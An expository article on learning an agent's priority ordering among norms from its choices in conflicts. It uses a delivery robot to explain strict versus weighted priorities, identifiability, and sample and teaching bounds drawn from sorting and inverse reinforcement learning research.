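# Learning a priority ordering among norms: what conflicts reveal and how many are needed

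## Rules, conflicts and what it means to learn an ordering

A priority ordering among norms ranks the rules an agent follows from most to least important. It determines what the agent does when it cannot follow them all. Researchers in linguistics, marketing, machine learning and robotics have all studied some version of the problem of inferring this ranking from the agent's choices alone. Lawyers call the rules norms, linguists call them constraints, and researchers who study consumer preferences call them attributes or cues. In each case, a rule is a requirement that an option satisfies or violates, possibly to a degree.

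Take a delivery robot that carries parcels through a town under five rules:

1. Do not injure anyone.
2. Keep off private land.
3. Stay on the pavement.
4. Arrive on time.
5. Keep quiet.

The list follows the robot's true order of priority. An observer knows the five rules but not their order. Five rules can be ordered in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 ways, so the observer starts with 120 candidates.

### What a choice reveals

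On Monday the robot comes to a fork. One route follows the pavement and gets the parcel there on time; the other cuts through a garden and takes longer. The robot takes the pavement. All 120 orderings predict this choice because no rule favours the garden route, so the observer learns nothing about priorities.

On Tuesday, scaffolding blocks the pavement. The robot can take the road and be on time, or wait for the workmen and be late. It waits, so the pavement rule outranks punctuality. This rules out half of the candidate orderings, leaving 60.

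Tuesday's choice is a conflict situation because no available option satisfies every rule, and different rules favour different options. *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2018) gives the same idea in logical form: two obligations conflict when both hold and the agent cannot meet both. The robot's rules are fine on paper, but the scaffolding makes it impossible to follow them all.

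An observer who did not yet know the rules would have learned more from Monday's choice. *NormGym* (2026), which tests whether a newcomer can pick up a group's norms, has 50 norms on matters such as access and queueing. Watching others comply narrows down which norm might be in force, and seeing someone punished is direct evidence. But learning which rules exist is a separate task from learning how they rank, and compliance on its own does not help with the ranking.

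Some conflicts need no learned ranking either. Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2024), in *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts*, list three standard ways to resolve a conflict between stated norms: prefer the most specific, the most recent, or the one from the highest authority. Their later system, described in *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (2026), handles a case where a woman first says that her children must hear about her health conditions and then forbids anyone to share her medical records. The prohibition takes precedence because it is later and broader. These methods don't resolve the robot's conflict, because its rules all came from one manufacturer on the same day and neither "on the pavement" nor "on time" is a special case of the other.

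Conflicts can involve more than two rules. On Wednesday the pavement is open but crowded. If the robot stays on it, it has to sound its buzzer and will still be late. If it takes the road, it will be quiet and on time. The robot stays on the pavement, so the pavement rule must outrank both punctuality and quiet, and 40 of the original 120 orderings fit everything seen so far. Had it taken the road, Wednesday's choice alone would have shown that punctuality or quiet outranks the pavement rule, but not which. Since Tuesday's choice showed that punctuality ranks below the pavement rule, it would have to be quiet. In general, the ranking condition is that at least one rule that favours the chosen option outranks every rule that favours the rejected one.

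### Strict priority and weights

All of this counting assumes that the robot follows strict priority. It chooses between two options using the highest-ranked rule on which they differ, regardless of the lower-ranked rules. The technical term is "lexicographic", because dictionaries order words in the same way, by the first letter that differs.

Schmitt and Martignon (2006), in *On the Complexity of Learning Lexicographic Strategies*, define the procedure for options written as strings of zeros and ones, where the first position at which two strings differ decides between them. They illustrate it with a quiz question from psychology that asks whether Düsseldorf or Hamburg has more inhabitants. Hamburg has a football team in the national league and Düsseldorf does not, which suggests that Hamburg is larger. But Düsseldorf has a single letter on its car licence plates where Hamburg has two,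 which suggests that Düsseldorf is larger. Given the same facts, a person who checks football first gets the right answer, and a person who checks the plates first gets the wrong one.

Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar (2022), in *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences*, cite half a dozen studies as evidence that people do reason by strict priority. But their own model allows for errors in choices, and it treats differences below some threshold as ties, which the next objective decides. For the robot, ten seconds late might count as on time.

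The main alternative is a set of weighted rules. Each rule has a numerical penalty for violating it, and the agent picks the option with the lowest total. Kasenberg and Scheutz built a simulated cleaning robot that works this way. Its weights are 1 for keeping the rooms clean, 5 for not interrupting people who are speaking, 200 for avoiding damage to itself and 40,000 for not letting humans come to harm. In one test, there is broken glass on the floor and the robot cannot warn anybody. Vacuuming the glass damages the robot, for a penalty of 200. Leaving it for a single time step carries an expected penalty of at least 5,001, because the human has a one-in-eight chance of walking in. The robot therefore vacuums, as would an agent that followed the same four rules in strict priority with human safety first.

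The two kinds of agent can also act differently. Suppose the delivery robot has weights of 1,000, 50, 20, 12 and 10, in the order of the list above, and faces Wednesday's crowded street again. Taking the road carries a penalty of 20, while staying on the pavement, late and buzzing, carries a penalty of 12 + 10 = 22. The weighted robot takes the road and the strict one stays on the pavement, although both rank the pavement above punctuality and above quiet. They would still act alike in any conflict between two single violations.

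Weights can imitate strict priority if each one exceeds the sum of all those below it, as with 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Breaking one rule then always counts for more than breaking any combination of lower rules. This works because each of the robot's rules is either broken or not. Kohli and Jedidi (2007), in *Representation and Inference of Lexicographic Preference Models and Their Variants*, point out that numerical scores can represent lexicographic preferences over discrete attributes, while a result known since at least 1954 shows that they cannot do so for two or more attributes that vary continuously. If the robot's lateness is counted in minutes without limit, a long enough delay will outweigh a trip into the road under any fixed weights.

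A ranking is total if it orders every pair of rules and partial if it leaves some pairs unordered. Suppose the manufacturer never decided between punctuality and quiet. The robot's ordering is then partial, and two total orderings agree with it, one for each way of ordering the pair. These are called its linear extensions. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) defines priority among an agent's default rules as a partial order and distinguishes fixed priorities from variable ones, which depend on context. A robot that put quiet above punctuality only after ten at night would have variable priorities, and an observer who assumed a fixed order would find its choices contradictory.

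### Three goals

"Learning the ordering" can mean recovering it exactly, predicting choices in situations like those already observed, or predicting choices in new kinds of situation. These goals are easy to confuse, and evidence that is enough for one can be useless for another.

Suppose the robot spends a month in the town centre, where the only conflicts are among pavement, punctuality and quiet. The observer soon learns the order of those three. Twenty of the 120 orderings remain, and they differ only in where they put injury and private land. Any of the twenty will correctly predict the robot's choices for another month in the town centre. Then the robot moves to a suburb with open lawns and has to choose between crossing one and arriving late. Ten of the twenty orderings predict that it will cross the lawn and ten that it will arrive late, so an ordering picked at random from the twenty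 is as likely to be wrong as right, despite its perfect record in the town centre.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out when such ambiguity matters. They study reward functions, which score each step of an agent's behaviour with a number, but the reasoning also applies to orderings. Any source of data sorts the candidates into groups whose members it cannot distinguish. The ambiguity is harmless for a given use if all members of a group lead to the same result in that use. Town-centre conflicts sort the 120 orderings into six groups of twenty. The orderings in a group all give the same results in the town centre, so the ambiguity is harmless there, but they give different results for lawns. Skalse and colleagues note that exact recovery is often unnecessary, and whether it is depends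 on what the learned ordering is for.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study the problem of inferring a reward function from behaviour. They argue that a designer who only wants to imitate an agent can accept wrong preferences if the imitation is good, but one who wants to understand the agent can't. They then prove that, under the usual models of how behaviour follows from reward, good guarantees in the original environment do not carry over when that environment starts responding differently to actions. However small the change, some pairs of reward functions that explained the old behaviour equally well are as far apart in the new environment as their distance measure allows. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an extreme example in which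 two experts in two environments share a reward function and the learner recovers its exact negative. Both experts still look approximately optimal under the negated reward, but optimising it in a third environment gives very bad results.

These are worst cases for reward functions with a great deal of freedom. Strict priority among five known rules leaves much less room for surprises, since a ranking of pavement over punctuality learned in the centre also holds in the suburb. Problems arise only from comparisons that the data never covered. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) suggests accepting that many rewards fit and generalising from a kind of average over all of them. For the robot on the lawn, a plain average over the twenty orderings gives even odds, which reflects the uncertainty but does little to help the robot choose.

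### Identifiability and the amount of data

An ordering is consistent if it would have produced every choice observed so far. In machine learning, the set of consistent orderings is called the "version space". As long as the robot's choices are reliable, each new choice either shrinks this set or leaves it unchanged.

An ordering is identifiable if unlimited data of the available kind would rule out every other ordering. The robot's ordering is not identifiable from town-centre conflicts, however many blocked pavements it meets. Suppose we also see the robot enter private land to avoid hitting a cyclist and, in another conflict, leave the pavement to keep off a lawn. The first conflict puts injury above land and the second puts land above pavement, so only one ordering remains. The rules in each of these two conflicts are an adjacent pair, meaning they are next to each other in the true ordering.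 If some pairs never conflict anywhere, the ordering may never be identifiable.

An ordering can be identifiable and still take a long time to learn, because the cyclist might turn up only once in ten years. Sample complexity measures this as the number of observations that are enough to reach a stated accuracy with a stated probability. *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* (2019) measures accuracy as the probability that the learned preference agrees with the subject's actual choice on a randomly drawn problem, which formalizes the goal of predicting choices in familiar situations.

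In probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, the learner receives random examples from an unknown distribution and must, with probability at least 1 − δ, produce a hypothesis that errs on at most a fraction ε of new examples from the same distribution. "Probably" refers to δ and "approximately" to ε. *Learning Time Dependent Choice* (2018) writes sample complexity as a function of both. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, an observer learning from a random sample of conflicts must have at least a 99% chance of producing a hypothesis that is right about at least 95% of new conflicts.

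That standard measures how often mistakes occur, not how serious they are. If one conflict in a thousand involves a risk of injury, an observer can rank "do not injure anyone" last, predict every other outcome correctly, and easily pass the 5 per cent test.

The number of random examples that PAC learning needs depends on how flexible the set of hypotheses is. The standard measure of this flexibility is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the size of the largest set of yes-or-no questions that the possible orderings can answer in every combination. Suppose the only rules are pavement, punctuality and quiet, and we ask whether pavement outranks punctuality and whether punctuality outranks quiet. All four combinations of answers are possible. If we also ask whether pavement outranks quiet, there are eight combinations, but "yes, yes, no" and "no, no, yes" are impossible because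 they would put the rules in a circle. So for these three rules and questions about pairs, the VC dimension is 2. Impossible combinations make learning feasible because they mean that some answers follow from others. Schmitt and Martignon explain that the number of random examples needed to come close to the smallest achievable error is proportional to the VC dimension.

### Who picks the conflicts

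The PAC framework assumes that the data arrive at random, as they do for an observer who follows the robot on its rounds. The learner can instead choose the conflicts, for instance by staging obstacles on a test track and picking each one based on the answers so far. A teacher who already knows the ordering can also choose them, as the manufacturer might for a demonstration.

*An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) uses a simple problem to show how much the number of examples needed depends on who chooses them. A learner has to locate a threshold between 0 and 1 to within 0.001, given that points below it have one label and points above it have the other. If the points are random, the learner needs about 1,000, because the typical gap between neighbours is one divided by the number of points. A learner who picks the points can ask for the label of the middle one,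 discard half of the interval and repeat, which takes about 10 points. A teacher who knows the threshold needs two, one just below it and one just above.

The robot's manufacturer could also teach with few demonstrations. Conflicts between norms that are adjacent in the ordering are enough, because the learner can infer other outcomes, such as injury against quiet, from those. But this depends on the manufacturer knowing how the learner draws conclusions. Zhu and colleagues give the case of teaching a straight line through the origin. A single example is enough for a learner that uses ordinary least squares, but the same example misleads a learner whose method shrinks its estimates towards zero. Similarly, if a demonstration were designed for a learner that assumes strict priority, a learner that assumes weights would have to guess their sizes.

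The teaching dimension is the smallest number of examples a teacher needs to single out the target. *Intuitiveness in Active Teaching* (2020) notes that it can be arbitrarily far from the VC dimension, so a claim that some number of conflicts is enough means little unless we know who chose them.

*Learning Time Dependent Choice* describes a mixed arrangement, in which situations arrive at random but the analyst decides which of them to ask about, and only the questions asked are counted. An observer of the robot could then ask many fewer questions by skipping every conflict for which all the consistent orderings give the same answer.

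## Conflicts between two rules at a time, with reliable answers

Tuesday's scaffolding forced a choice between two rules, staying on the pavement and arriving on time. Suppose every conflict involves just two rules, and the robot always follows the same total ordering. Five rules make 10 pairs, and n rules make N = n(n − 1)/2, which is 45 for ten rules and 190 for twenty. Each conflict shows which of two rules ranks higher, so learning the ordering is the same problem as sorting a list by comparing two items at a time. Computer scientists have studied sorting for decades, so the number of conflicts needed is known unusually precisely. These results assume that every answer is right; Ren, Liu and Shroff (2019), in *On Sample Complexity Upper and Lower Bounds for Exact Ranking*, study the number of comparisons needed when answers are noisy.

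### Why the adjacent pairs decide

Suppose an observer has seen the robot resolve every pair except private land against pavement. Swapping those two rules in the true ordering gives injury, pavement, land, punctuality, quiet. Injury still outranks everything else, and land and pavement both still outrank punctuality and quiet. The swapped ordering gives the right answer for all nine observed pairs, so the observer can't tell which of the two orderings is the true one.

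The same is true of any two neighbours in any ordering. Every other rule ranks either above both or below both, so swapping the neighbours changes only the answer to their own conflict. An observer who has not seen that conflict is therefore left with at least two possible orderings, even after seeing every other conflict.

Conversely, the adjacent pairs are enough, because every other comparison follows from them, as in the manufacturer's demonstrations. So the data determine the ordering if and only if they include all n − 1 adjacent pairs.

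The observer can therefore do without the conflicts whose outcomes are most predictable. For example, seeing the robot choose a thousand times between injuring a pedestrian and sounding its buzzer would not help to rank the rules about land and pavement. The observer also doesn't have to know in advance which pairs of rules are adjacent. The ordering is complete exactly when the answers link all the rules in a single chain.

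### A teacher who knows the ordering

A teacher can convey the whole order by showing only the n − 1 adjacent pairs, which is 4 conflicts for the delivery robot, 9 for ten rules and 19 for twenty. Goldman, Rivest and Schapire (1993) give this count in *Learning Binary Relations and Total Orders* and note that no smaller set specifies the order. The smallest set is also unique, because any set that specifies the order must contain every adjacent pair.

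This assumes the learner already knows that the ordering is total. Ansari, Dutta and Das (2026) drop that assumption in *Identifiability and Order-Dimension Limits of In-Context Learning on Partial Orders*, which studies what the examples in a language model's prompt logically determine about an ordering. Their learner allows for pairs that have no ranking. A total ordering still requires n − 1 examples, but an ordering with unranked pairs requires more, because the teacher must also rule out rankings that the learner might otherwise assume.

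For the robot whose manufacturer never ranked punctuality against quiet, Ansari and colleagues' formula gives six examples. Four are positive: injury over land, land over pavement, pavement over punctuality, and pavement over quiet. The other two are negative, that punctuality does not outrank quiet and that quiet does not outrank punctuality. Five rules with no ranking among them would take n(n − 1) = 20 examples, all negative. But a single choice seems unable to supply a negative example, because the robot has to do something in every conflict and whatever it does looks like a ranking.

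### A learner who chooses the conflicts

A learner who stages conflicts on a test track doesn't know which pairs of rules are adjacent in the ordering. Alanazi, Mouhoub and Zilles (2018), in *The Complexity of Learning of Acyclic Conditional Preference Networks*, use the general fact that such a learner needs, in the worst case, at least as many questions as a teacher needs examples for the hardest case. For orderings, this gives a minimum of n − 1 questions, but a counting argument gives a much higher minimum.

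A conflict between two rules has two possible outcomes, so it divides the consistent orderings into two groups, and the answer eliminates one of them. In the worst case, the larger group survives, leaving at least half the orderings. With n rules there are n! orderings at the start, so at least n!/2^q remain after q conflicts in the worst case, and getting down to one takes at least log₂(n!) conflicts, rounded up. With five rules, the worst-case count can at best fall from 120 to 60, 30, 15, 8, 4, 2 and then 1, which takes seven conflicts. With ten rules there are 3,628,800 orderings and the minimum is 22 conflicts. With twenty rules it is 62.

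Sorting procedures come very close to this. One of the best is merge insertion, also called the Ford–Johnson algorithm. It begins by comparing items in pairs, ranks the winners, and then inserts the remaining items into the growing chain in an order that wastes few comparisons. On the robot it could go like this:

1. Punctuality against quiet. The robot favours punctuality.
2. Land against pavement. It favours land.
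3. Land against punctuality, the winners so far. It favours land, so the chain is land, punctuality, quiet, with pavement somewhere below land.
4. Injury against punctuality, the middle of the chain. It favours injury.
5. Injury against land. It favours injury, which goes to the top.
6. Pavement against punctuality. It favours pavement, which fits between land and punctuality.

Four of these six conflicts are the adjacent pairs, which have to be included. The other two, land against punctuality and injury against punctuality, were needed because the adjacent pairs were not known in advance. The robot's ordering is one of eight, out of 120, that take six conflicts under this procedure. The other 112 take seven.

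According to *Lower Bounds for Sorting 16, 17, and 18 Elements* (2022), merge insertion is optimal for every n up to 11, so 22 conflicts are enough for ten rules. Its worst case for twenty rules is 62, which is also the minimum. The exact minimum for larger lists has long been an open question. For 28 items, log₂(n!) rounds up to 98, but the best known method needs 99 comparisons in the worst case, and for 47 items there are better methods than merge insertion. The margins are small, however. Stober and Weiß (2019), in *On the Average Case of MergeInsertion*, show that merge insertion uses at most n log₂ n − 1.4005n comparisons on average, plus a term that matters less as n grows. Since log₂(n!) is about n log₂ n − 1.4427n, the average exceeds it by at most about one comparison for every 24 items in large lists.

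A learner can start from someone else's incomplete records. Goldman and colleagues use a theorem by Kahn and Saks, which guarantees that as long as more than one ordering is consistent with the comparisons so far, comparing some pair will eliminate at least 3/11 of the remaining orderings, whatever the answer. The learner can therefore always finish within about 2.2 times the theoretical minimum number of comparisons, and often does better. For example, 20 orderings remained after the month in the town centre. Two staged conflicts are enough to place injury among the three rules already ranked, and three more to place land among the four, for a total of five. A teacher would need only two, injury against land and land against pavement.

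### An observer who takes what comes

An observer who follows the robot cannot choose which rules conflict. Suppose each conflict is equally likely to involve any of the N pairs, and pairs can repeat. The observer has to wait until all n − 1 adjacent pairs have come into conflict.

This is the coupon collector's problem, in which someone buys packets at random until they have the full set of coupons. When k adjacent pairs are still missing, the next conflict supplies one of them with probability k/N, so the average wait is N/k conflicts. Adding up the waits from k = n − 1 down to k = 1 gives

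N × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(n − 1)) = N × H(n − 1),

where H is the harmonic number, the name for the sum in brackets. For ten rules this is 45 × 2.829, or about 127 conflicts. For twenty it is 190 × 3.548, or about 674.

If pairs never repeat, as when an observer works through a shuffled list of all N, the average is lower. The n − 1 adjacent pairs divide the other N − (n − 1) pairs in the shuffled list into n stretches: one before the first adjacent pair, one after the last, and the rest in between. By symmetry all the stretches have the same average length. The observer can stop at the last adjacent pair and saves only the final stretch, so the average number of pairs seen is

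N − (N − n + 1)/n = (n − 1)(N + 1)/n.

For ten rules that is about 41 of the 45 pairs, and for twenty about 181 of the 190.

| Rules | Pairs | Teacher | Learner who chooses (worst case) | Random, no repeats (average) | Random, with repeats (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 4 | 7 | 9 | 21 |
| 10 | 45 | 9 | 22 | 41 | 127 |
| 20 | 190 | 19 | 62 | 181 | 674 |

Random observation takes so many conflicts because the observer needs to see every adjacent pair of rules, and most conflicts are between rules that are not adjacent. The share of pairs that are adjacent is (n − 1)/N = 2/n, which is one in five for ten rules and one in ten for twenty. A learner who chooses the conflicts can use each answer to steer towards adjacent pairs, but a random sequence does not depend on earlier answers. On average, with ten rules, the first adjacent pair appears after 5 conflicts, and the last takes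 another 45 once all the others have appeared, which is more than a third of the total.

Predicting how conflicts will be resolved is much easier than recovering the exact ordering. If only the order of two neighbouring rules is still unknown, a wrong guess affects one pair in 45 for ten rules, or one in 190 for twenty. Goldman and colleagues count wrong predictions instead of observations, using the example of a gambler who bets on every match in a basketball tournament where the higher-ranked team always wins. One strategy, the halving algorithm, is to predict the result implied by most of the orderings still consistent with earlier matches. Each wrong prediction then eliminates at least half of those orderings, so there can be at most log₂(n!) mistakes, whatever order the matches come in. For ten rules, that is at most 21 wrong predictions however many conflicts there are, including the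 127 or so that exact recovery takes on average.

Finding the majority means counting consistent orderings, which is computationally hard for long lists. Goldman and colleagues use random sampling instead, and with high probability their version makes at most slightly more than n log₂ n mistakes. A gambler who can choose the order of the matches need lose no more than n − 1 bets. Peter Winkler's method brings in the teams one at a time and matches each newcomer against the teams already placed, from the top down, betting each time that the newcomer ranks lower. The first lost bet fixes the newcomer's position, so the gambler makes at most one mistake per newcomer, though the method may take many matches.

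These averages all assume that every pair is equally likely to come up, which is unlikely in practice. If one adjacent pair accounts for a fraction p of all conflicts, the average wait for that pair alone is 1/p conflicts. So if an adjacent pair comes up only once in 10,000 conflicts, the average number of conflicts needed to learn the whole ordering is above 10,000, even for the five-rule robot.

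### Known structure among the rules

The minimum of 22 conflicts for ten rules holds only if all 3,628,800 orderings are possible. In *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, Jamieson and Nowak (2011) study the case where the learner knows something about how the items relate to one another. They assume that each item has a known position in a space of d dimensions, and that items are ranked by their distance from an unknown reference point, nearest first. For example, songs might be positioned by tempo and loudness, with one listener's taste as the reference point.

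Suppose ten rules have known positions on a line that runs from protecting strangers to pleasing the customer, and the manufacturer ranks them by how close they are to its own position. The order of any two rules then depends on which side of their midpoint the manufacturer is on. The 45 midpoints divide the line into 46 intervals, each with its own ordering. A learner can find the right interval in six conflicts by repeatedly testing a midpoint near the middle of the remaining range.

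Six is fewer than the nine that a teacher needed without this structure. The adjacent-pair result assumed that swapping two adjacent rules always gives another possible ordering, but on the line most swaps give an ordering that no position of the manufacturer would generate. The data therefore needs to include only the adjacent pairs whose swap gives another possible ordering. There are at most two such pairs, one for each end of the interval, so a teacher needs at most two conflicts.

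When the rules are points in a plane, the lines halfway between each pair cut it into cells, one for each possible ordering. Ten rules in general position give 916 cells, so the lower bound is 10 conflicts. In d dimensions, the number of possible orderings of n rules grows like n^(2d) for large n, far more slowly than n!, so Jamieson and Nowak's lower bound is about 2d log₂ n. No learner can always match this bound in two or more dimensions, because some arrangements of the rules produce a cell with n − 1 sides, and identifying that cell takes at least n − 1 conflicts. Jamieson and Nowak therefore study the average number of conflicts needed when all possible orderings are equally likely.

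Their algorithm takes the items in random order and asks about a pair only if the earlier answers and the known positions don't already determine the outcome. This happens less often as the cell shrinks. Once k items are in place, the chance that a given comparison with the next item is still undetermined is at most a constant times d/k². There are k such comparisons, so the next item needs on the order of d/k questions, and the total over all n items is proportional to d log n. In simulations with 100 items and between 1 and 100 dimensions, the number of questions never exceeded twice the lower bound. For 100 items in two dimensions, that lower bound is 24 comparisons, compared with 525 for 100 items without structure.

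Structure helps an observer far less when the observer cannot choose which pairs to see. Jamieson and Nowak say that m different pairs drawn at random from all N identify a ranking in d dimensions with probability C(m, d)/C(N, d), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to pick b things out of a. They state this as an equality, but their proof shows only that the probability is no higher than this, because it counts d sides for each cell and many cells have more. By this formula, an even chance of identifying the ranking of a long list requires at least 71 per cent of all pairs in two dimensions and 93 per cent in ten.

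The formula is exact when d = n − 1, because every ordering is then possible and each cell has exactly n − 1 sides, one for each adjacent pair. With ten rules and no structure, 22 well-chosen conflicts are always enough to determine the ordering, but 22 different pairs drawn at random have only about one chance in 1,800 of determining it. Drawing 30 of the 45 pairs at random raises the chance to just 1.6 per cent, and even odds require 42.

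Whether a set of norms has this kind of low-dimensional structure has to be tested, and a wrong map would mislead the learner. Jamieson and Nowak assume in their theory that the positions are known, but they had to estimate them to test the method on human judgements of 100 sounds. The best two-dimensional map they found disagreed with the judgements on 23 per cent of pairs, and the best three-dimensional map on 21 per cent. Human inconsistency may explain some of this error, but it is a lot for a method that infers most of its answers from the map.

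*Average-case Complexity of Teaching Convex Polytopes via Halfspace Queries* (2020) keeps Jamieson and Nowak's assumption about positions but has a teacher choose the comparisons that enclose the correct cell.

In *Sorting from Counterexamples* (Alon, Moran and Moran, 2026), the learner proposes a complete ordering in each round, and a supervisor either confirms it or points out one pair in the wrong order. This would suit a manufacturer who can spot a mistake in a list of priorities more easily than write the list. Building each proposal by majority vote on each pair, among the orderings consistent with the supervisor's answers so far, can fail because the votes can form a cycle. If one ordering ranks pavement first, then punctuality, then quiet, a second ranks punctuality, quiet, pavement, and a third ranks quiet, pavement, punctuality, then two of the three put pavement above punctuality,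 two put punctuality above quiet, and two put quiet above pavement, so no list can agree with all three votes.

Alon and colleagues avoid the circle by giving each ordering an equal share of the volume of an n-dimensional cube. The learner proposes the ordering at the centre of mass of the region that is still consistent, and any correction then removes at least 1/e of that region (about 37 per cent), by a theorem in geometry. Ten rules therefore require at most 32 corrections. For n rules the limit is proportional to n log n, as for ordinary sorting, and each false correction can add a number of rounds proportional to n. The supervisor does not have to point out every adjacent pair, because confirming a proposal settles all its pairs at once. For rankings with a d-dimensional structure, they prove that a number of rounds proportional to d² log n is enough and that some cases need d log n.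 They leave open whether the extra factor of d is necessary.

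## When some pairs of rules never conflict

The sorting results assume that any two rules can conflict, but in practice many pairs never do. The delivery robot might work for years without having to choose between keeping off private land and keeping quiet. Whether the observer can determine the full ordering without seeing that conflict depends on where the two rules rank, which is what the observer is trying to find out.

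### The conflict graph

A conflict graph shows each rule as a dot, called a node, and joins two dots with a line, called an edge, if their rules can conflict.

Removing the edge between land and pavement leaves the delivery robot's observer with two possible orderings, because those rules are adjacent in the priority ordering. Removing the edge between land and quiet instead leaves the ordering fully determined, because the adjacent pairs already settle how those two rank. The graph is missing one edge in both cases, and they can't be distinguished from the graph alone.

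Suppose one pair among ten rules never conflicts. The other 44 conflicts leave the order of that pair unknown only if the two rules are adjacent in the ordering, as they are in one fifth of all orderings. An observer who has seen those 44 conflicts can tell when this has happened, because the results don't link all ten rules in a single chain.

When the agent's answers are reliable, an ordering is identifiable only if each rule shares an edge with the next one down. Those edges form a Hamiltonian path, a route through the graph that visits every node exactly once, so no ordering can be recovered exactly if the graph has no such path. Suppose punctuality can conflict with each of nine other rules, but those nine never conflict with one another. Any route from one of the nine to another has to pass through punctuality, so no route can visit all ten exactly once. If punctuality ranks sixth,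 the observer learns which five rules are above it and which four are below, but 5! × 4! = 2,880 orderings remain possible. This graph is connected, and that can be enough to recover the ordering when the agent makes mistakes, if the error rates show how far apart two rules are.

Larger gaps can make every ordering unidentifiable. Say a courier's robot has three rules for the street and three for the warehouse. On the street it ranks avoiding injury first, then staying on the pavement, then being on time. In the warehouse it ranks keeping the fire exits clear first, then not dropping parcels, then saving the battery. It never has to weigh a street rule against a warehouse rule, so an observer can learn both lists and still not know how they interleave. Choosing which three of the six places go to the street rules fixes the combined ordering, so there are 6!/(3!3!) = 20 possibilities. With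 five rules in each list there would be 252.

An observer can learn a great deal or almost nothing from a single conflict between the lists. If punctuality, the lowest street rule, outranks the fire exits, the highest warehouse rule, only one of the 20 orderings remains possible. If the fire exits outrank punctuality, 19 remain. A conflict between the two middle rules, pavement and parcels, leaves 10, whichever ranks higher.

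### Why a conflict is missing

The street and warehouse rules never conflict because they never apply in the same place, so their relative order has no effect on what the robot does. The missing order is harmless as long as the robot keeps to its old routine. But if the courier sends it to a shop whose loading bay opens onto a narrow street, it may have to wait either on the pavement, where it blocks a fire exit, or in the road. Its years of faultless records contain no evidence about which it would choose. The robot may not even have an order for these rules, since the people who wrote the two lists had no reason to compare them.

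Two rules can safely be treated as compatible only if the robot can satisfy both without breaking a higher-priority rule. For example, the robot might be able to stay on the pavement and arrive on time by driving into a queue of people. The injury rule excludes that option, and the remaining options may still force the robot to choose between staying on the pavement and arriving on time.

In other cases the two rules do disagree, but a higher rule always decides. Imagine a town where some stretches of pavement are privately owned, and all of them run beside fast roads. When the robot reaches one, it can stay on the pavement and enter private land, or take the road and risk an accident. The land rule outranks the pavement rule, but the robot stays on the pavement because the injury rule outranks both. Its choice is therefore no evidence of how the land and pavement rules are ranked, and an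 observer who concluded from it that the pavement rule ranks higher would be wrong.

This gap is harmless in the town too, because the injury rule still determines what the robot does. It starts to matter on the first quiet road, where the robot leaves the pavement to keep off private land and surprises anyone who read its earlier choices carelessly. It would also matter on the same streets if the manufacturer moved the injury rule down the list or narrowed it to serious accidents.

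Finally, the conflict may be possible in the robot's ordinary surroundings but not have happened yet, like the cyclist who turns up once in ten years. The gap then matters in familiar situations, though rarely. If a pair made up 0.3 per cent of conflicts, there would be only a 5 per cent chance of never seeing it in 1,000 random ones. An observer who has seen 1,000 without it can therefore be fairly confident that it is rarer than that, but cannot conclude that it is impossible. Observing the conflict once closes the gap, and someone with a test track can stage it instead of waiting. But if the rules really are compatible in ordinary surroundings, staging a conflict means building a situation that the robot has never faced, and the result shows how it behaves in strange surroundings.

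### Counting what remains

The answers an observer has seen define a partial ordering, and the orderings consistent with them are its linear extensions. As in sorting from scratch, the base-2 logarithm of the number of consistent orderings is a lower bound on the number of further conflicts needed in the worst case. The street and warehouse lists leave 20 consistent orderings, and log₂ 20 is about 4.3, so at least five conflicts between the lists are needed in the worst case. Five are also enough, because merging two sorted lists of three takes at most five comparisons.

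This works in general if the learner can ask about any pair. Rutschmann (2026), in *Sorting under Partial Information with Optimal Preprocessing Time via Unified Bound Heaps*, traces the problem to Michael Fredman, who showed in 1976 that log₂ e comparisons plus a multiple of n are enough, where e is the number of linear extensions. In 1984, the theorem of Kahn and Saks that Goldman and colleagues relied on removed the extra term but multiplied log₂ e by a constant. Kahn and Saks's method took exponential time to plan the questions. Later work reduced the planning time, and Rutschmann reduces it to a constant multiple of the number of known rankings.

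Finding e itself is hard. Graham Brightwell and Peter Winkler proved in 1991 that counting linear extensions is #P-complete, meaning it is as hard as counting the solutions to any puzzle whose solutions are quick to check. They conjectured that the problem stays this hard even when no three items form a chain, so that each item is ranked only above others or only below them. Dittmer and Pak (2020) proved this conjecture in *Counting linear extensions of restricted posets*.

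Counting the possible orderings is practical for short lists of rules. *Counting Linear Extensions of Sparse Posets* (Kangas, Hankala and colleagues, 2016) gives the running time of the best general method as 2ⁿ × n for n rules, up to a constant factor. For twenty rules that is about 21 million steps, which a laptop can easily handle. For 200 rules the number of steps has 63 digits. The paper also offers faster methods for partial orderings with few direct links between rules.

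Sampling is an alternative to counting. Huang, Kannan and Khanna (2011), in *Algorithms for the Generalized Sorting Problem*, assign each item a random number between 0 and 1, subject to the rankings already known. Each draw gives a random ordering consistent with those rankings. For n items, 2(n + 1)² ln n draws are enough to estimate every item's average position to within one place, with probability at least 1 − 1/n². For ten rules, about 560 draws give 99 per cent confidence. The estimates give a rule's probable position, assuming all the remaining orderings are equally likely.

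### Sorting with forbidden comparisons

Suppose a learner can stage conflicts only between rules joined by an edge in the graph. Computer scientists call this problem generalized sorting. Huang and colleagues motivate it with an academic department that must rank job candidates from letters of recommendation and can compare two candidates only if some letter writer knows both.

Ordinary sorting methods fail when some pairs of rules never conflict. Quicksort, for example, picks one item and compares all the others with it, but an arbitrary rule may conflict with only a few others. The guarantee of Kahn and Saks also fails, because the pair whose comparison would rule out a substantial share of the remaining orderings may never conflict.

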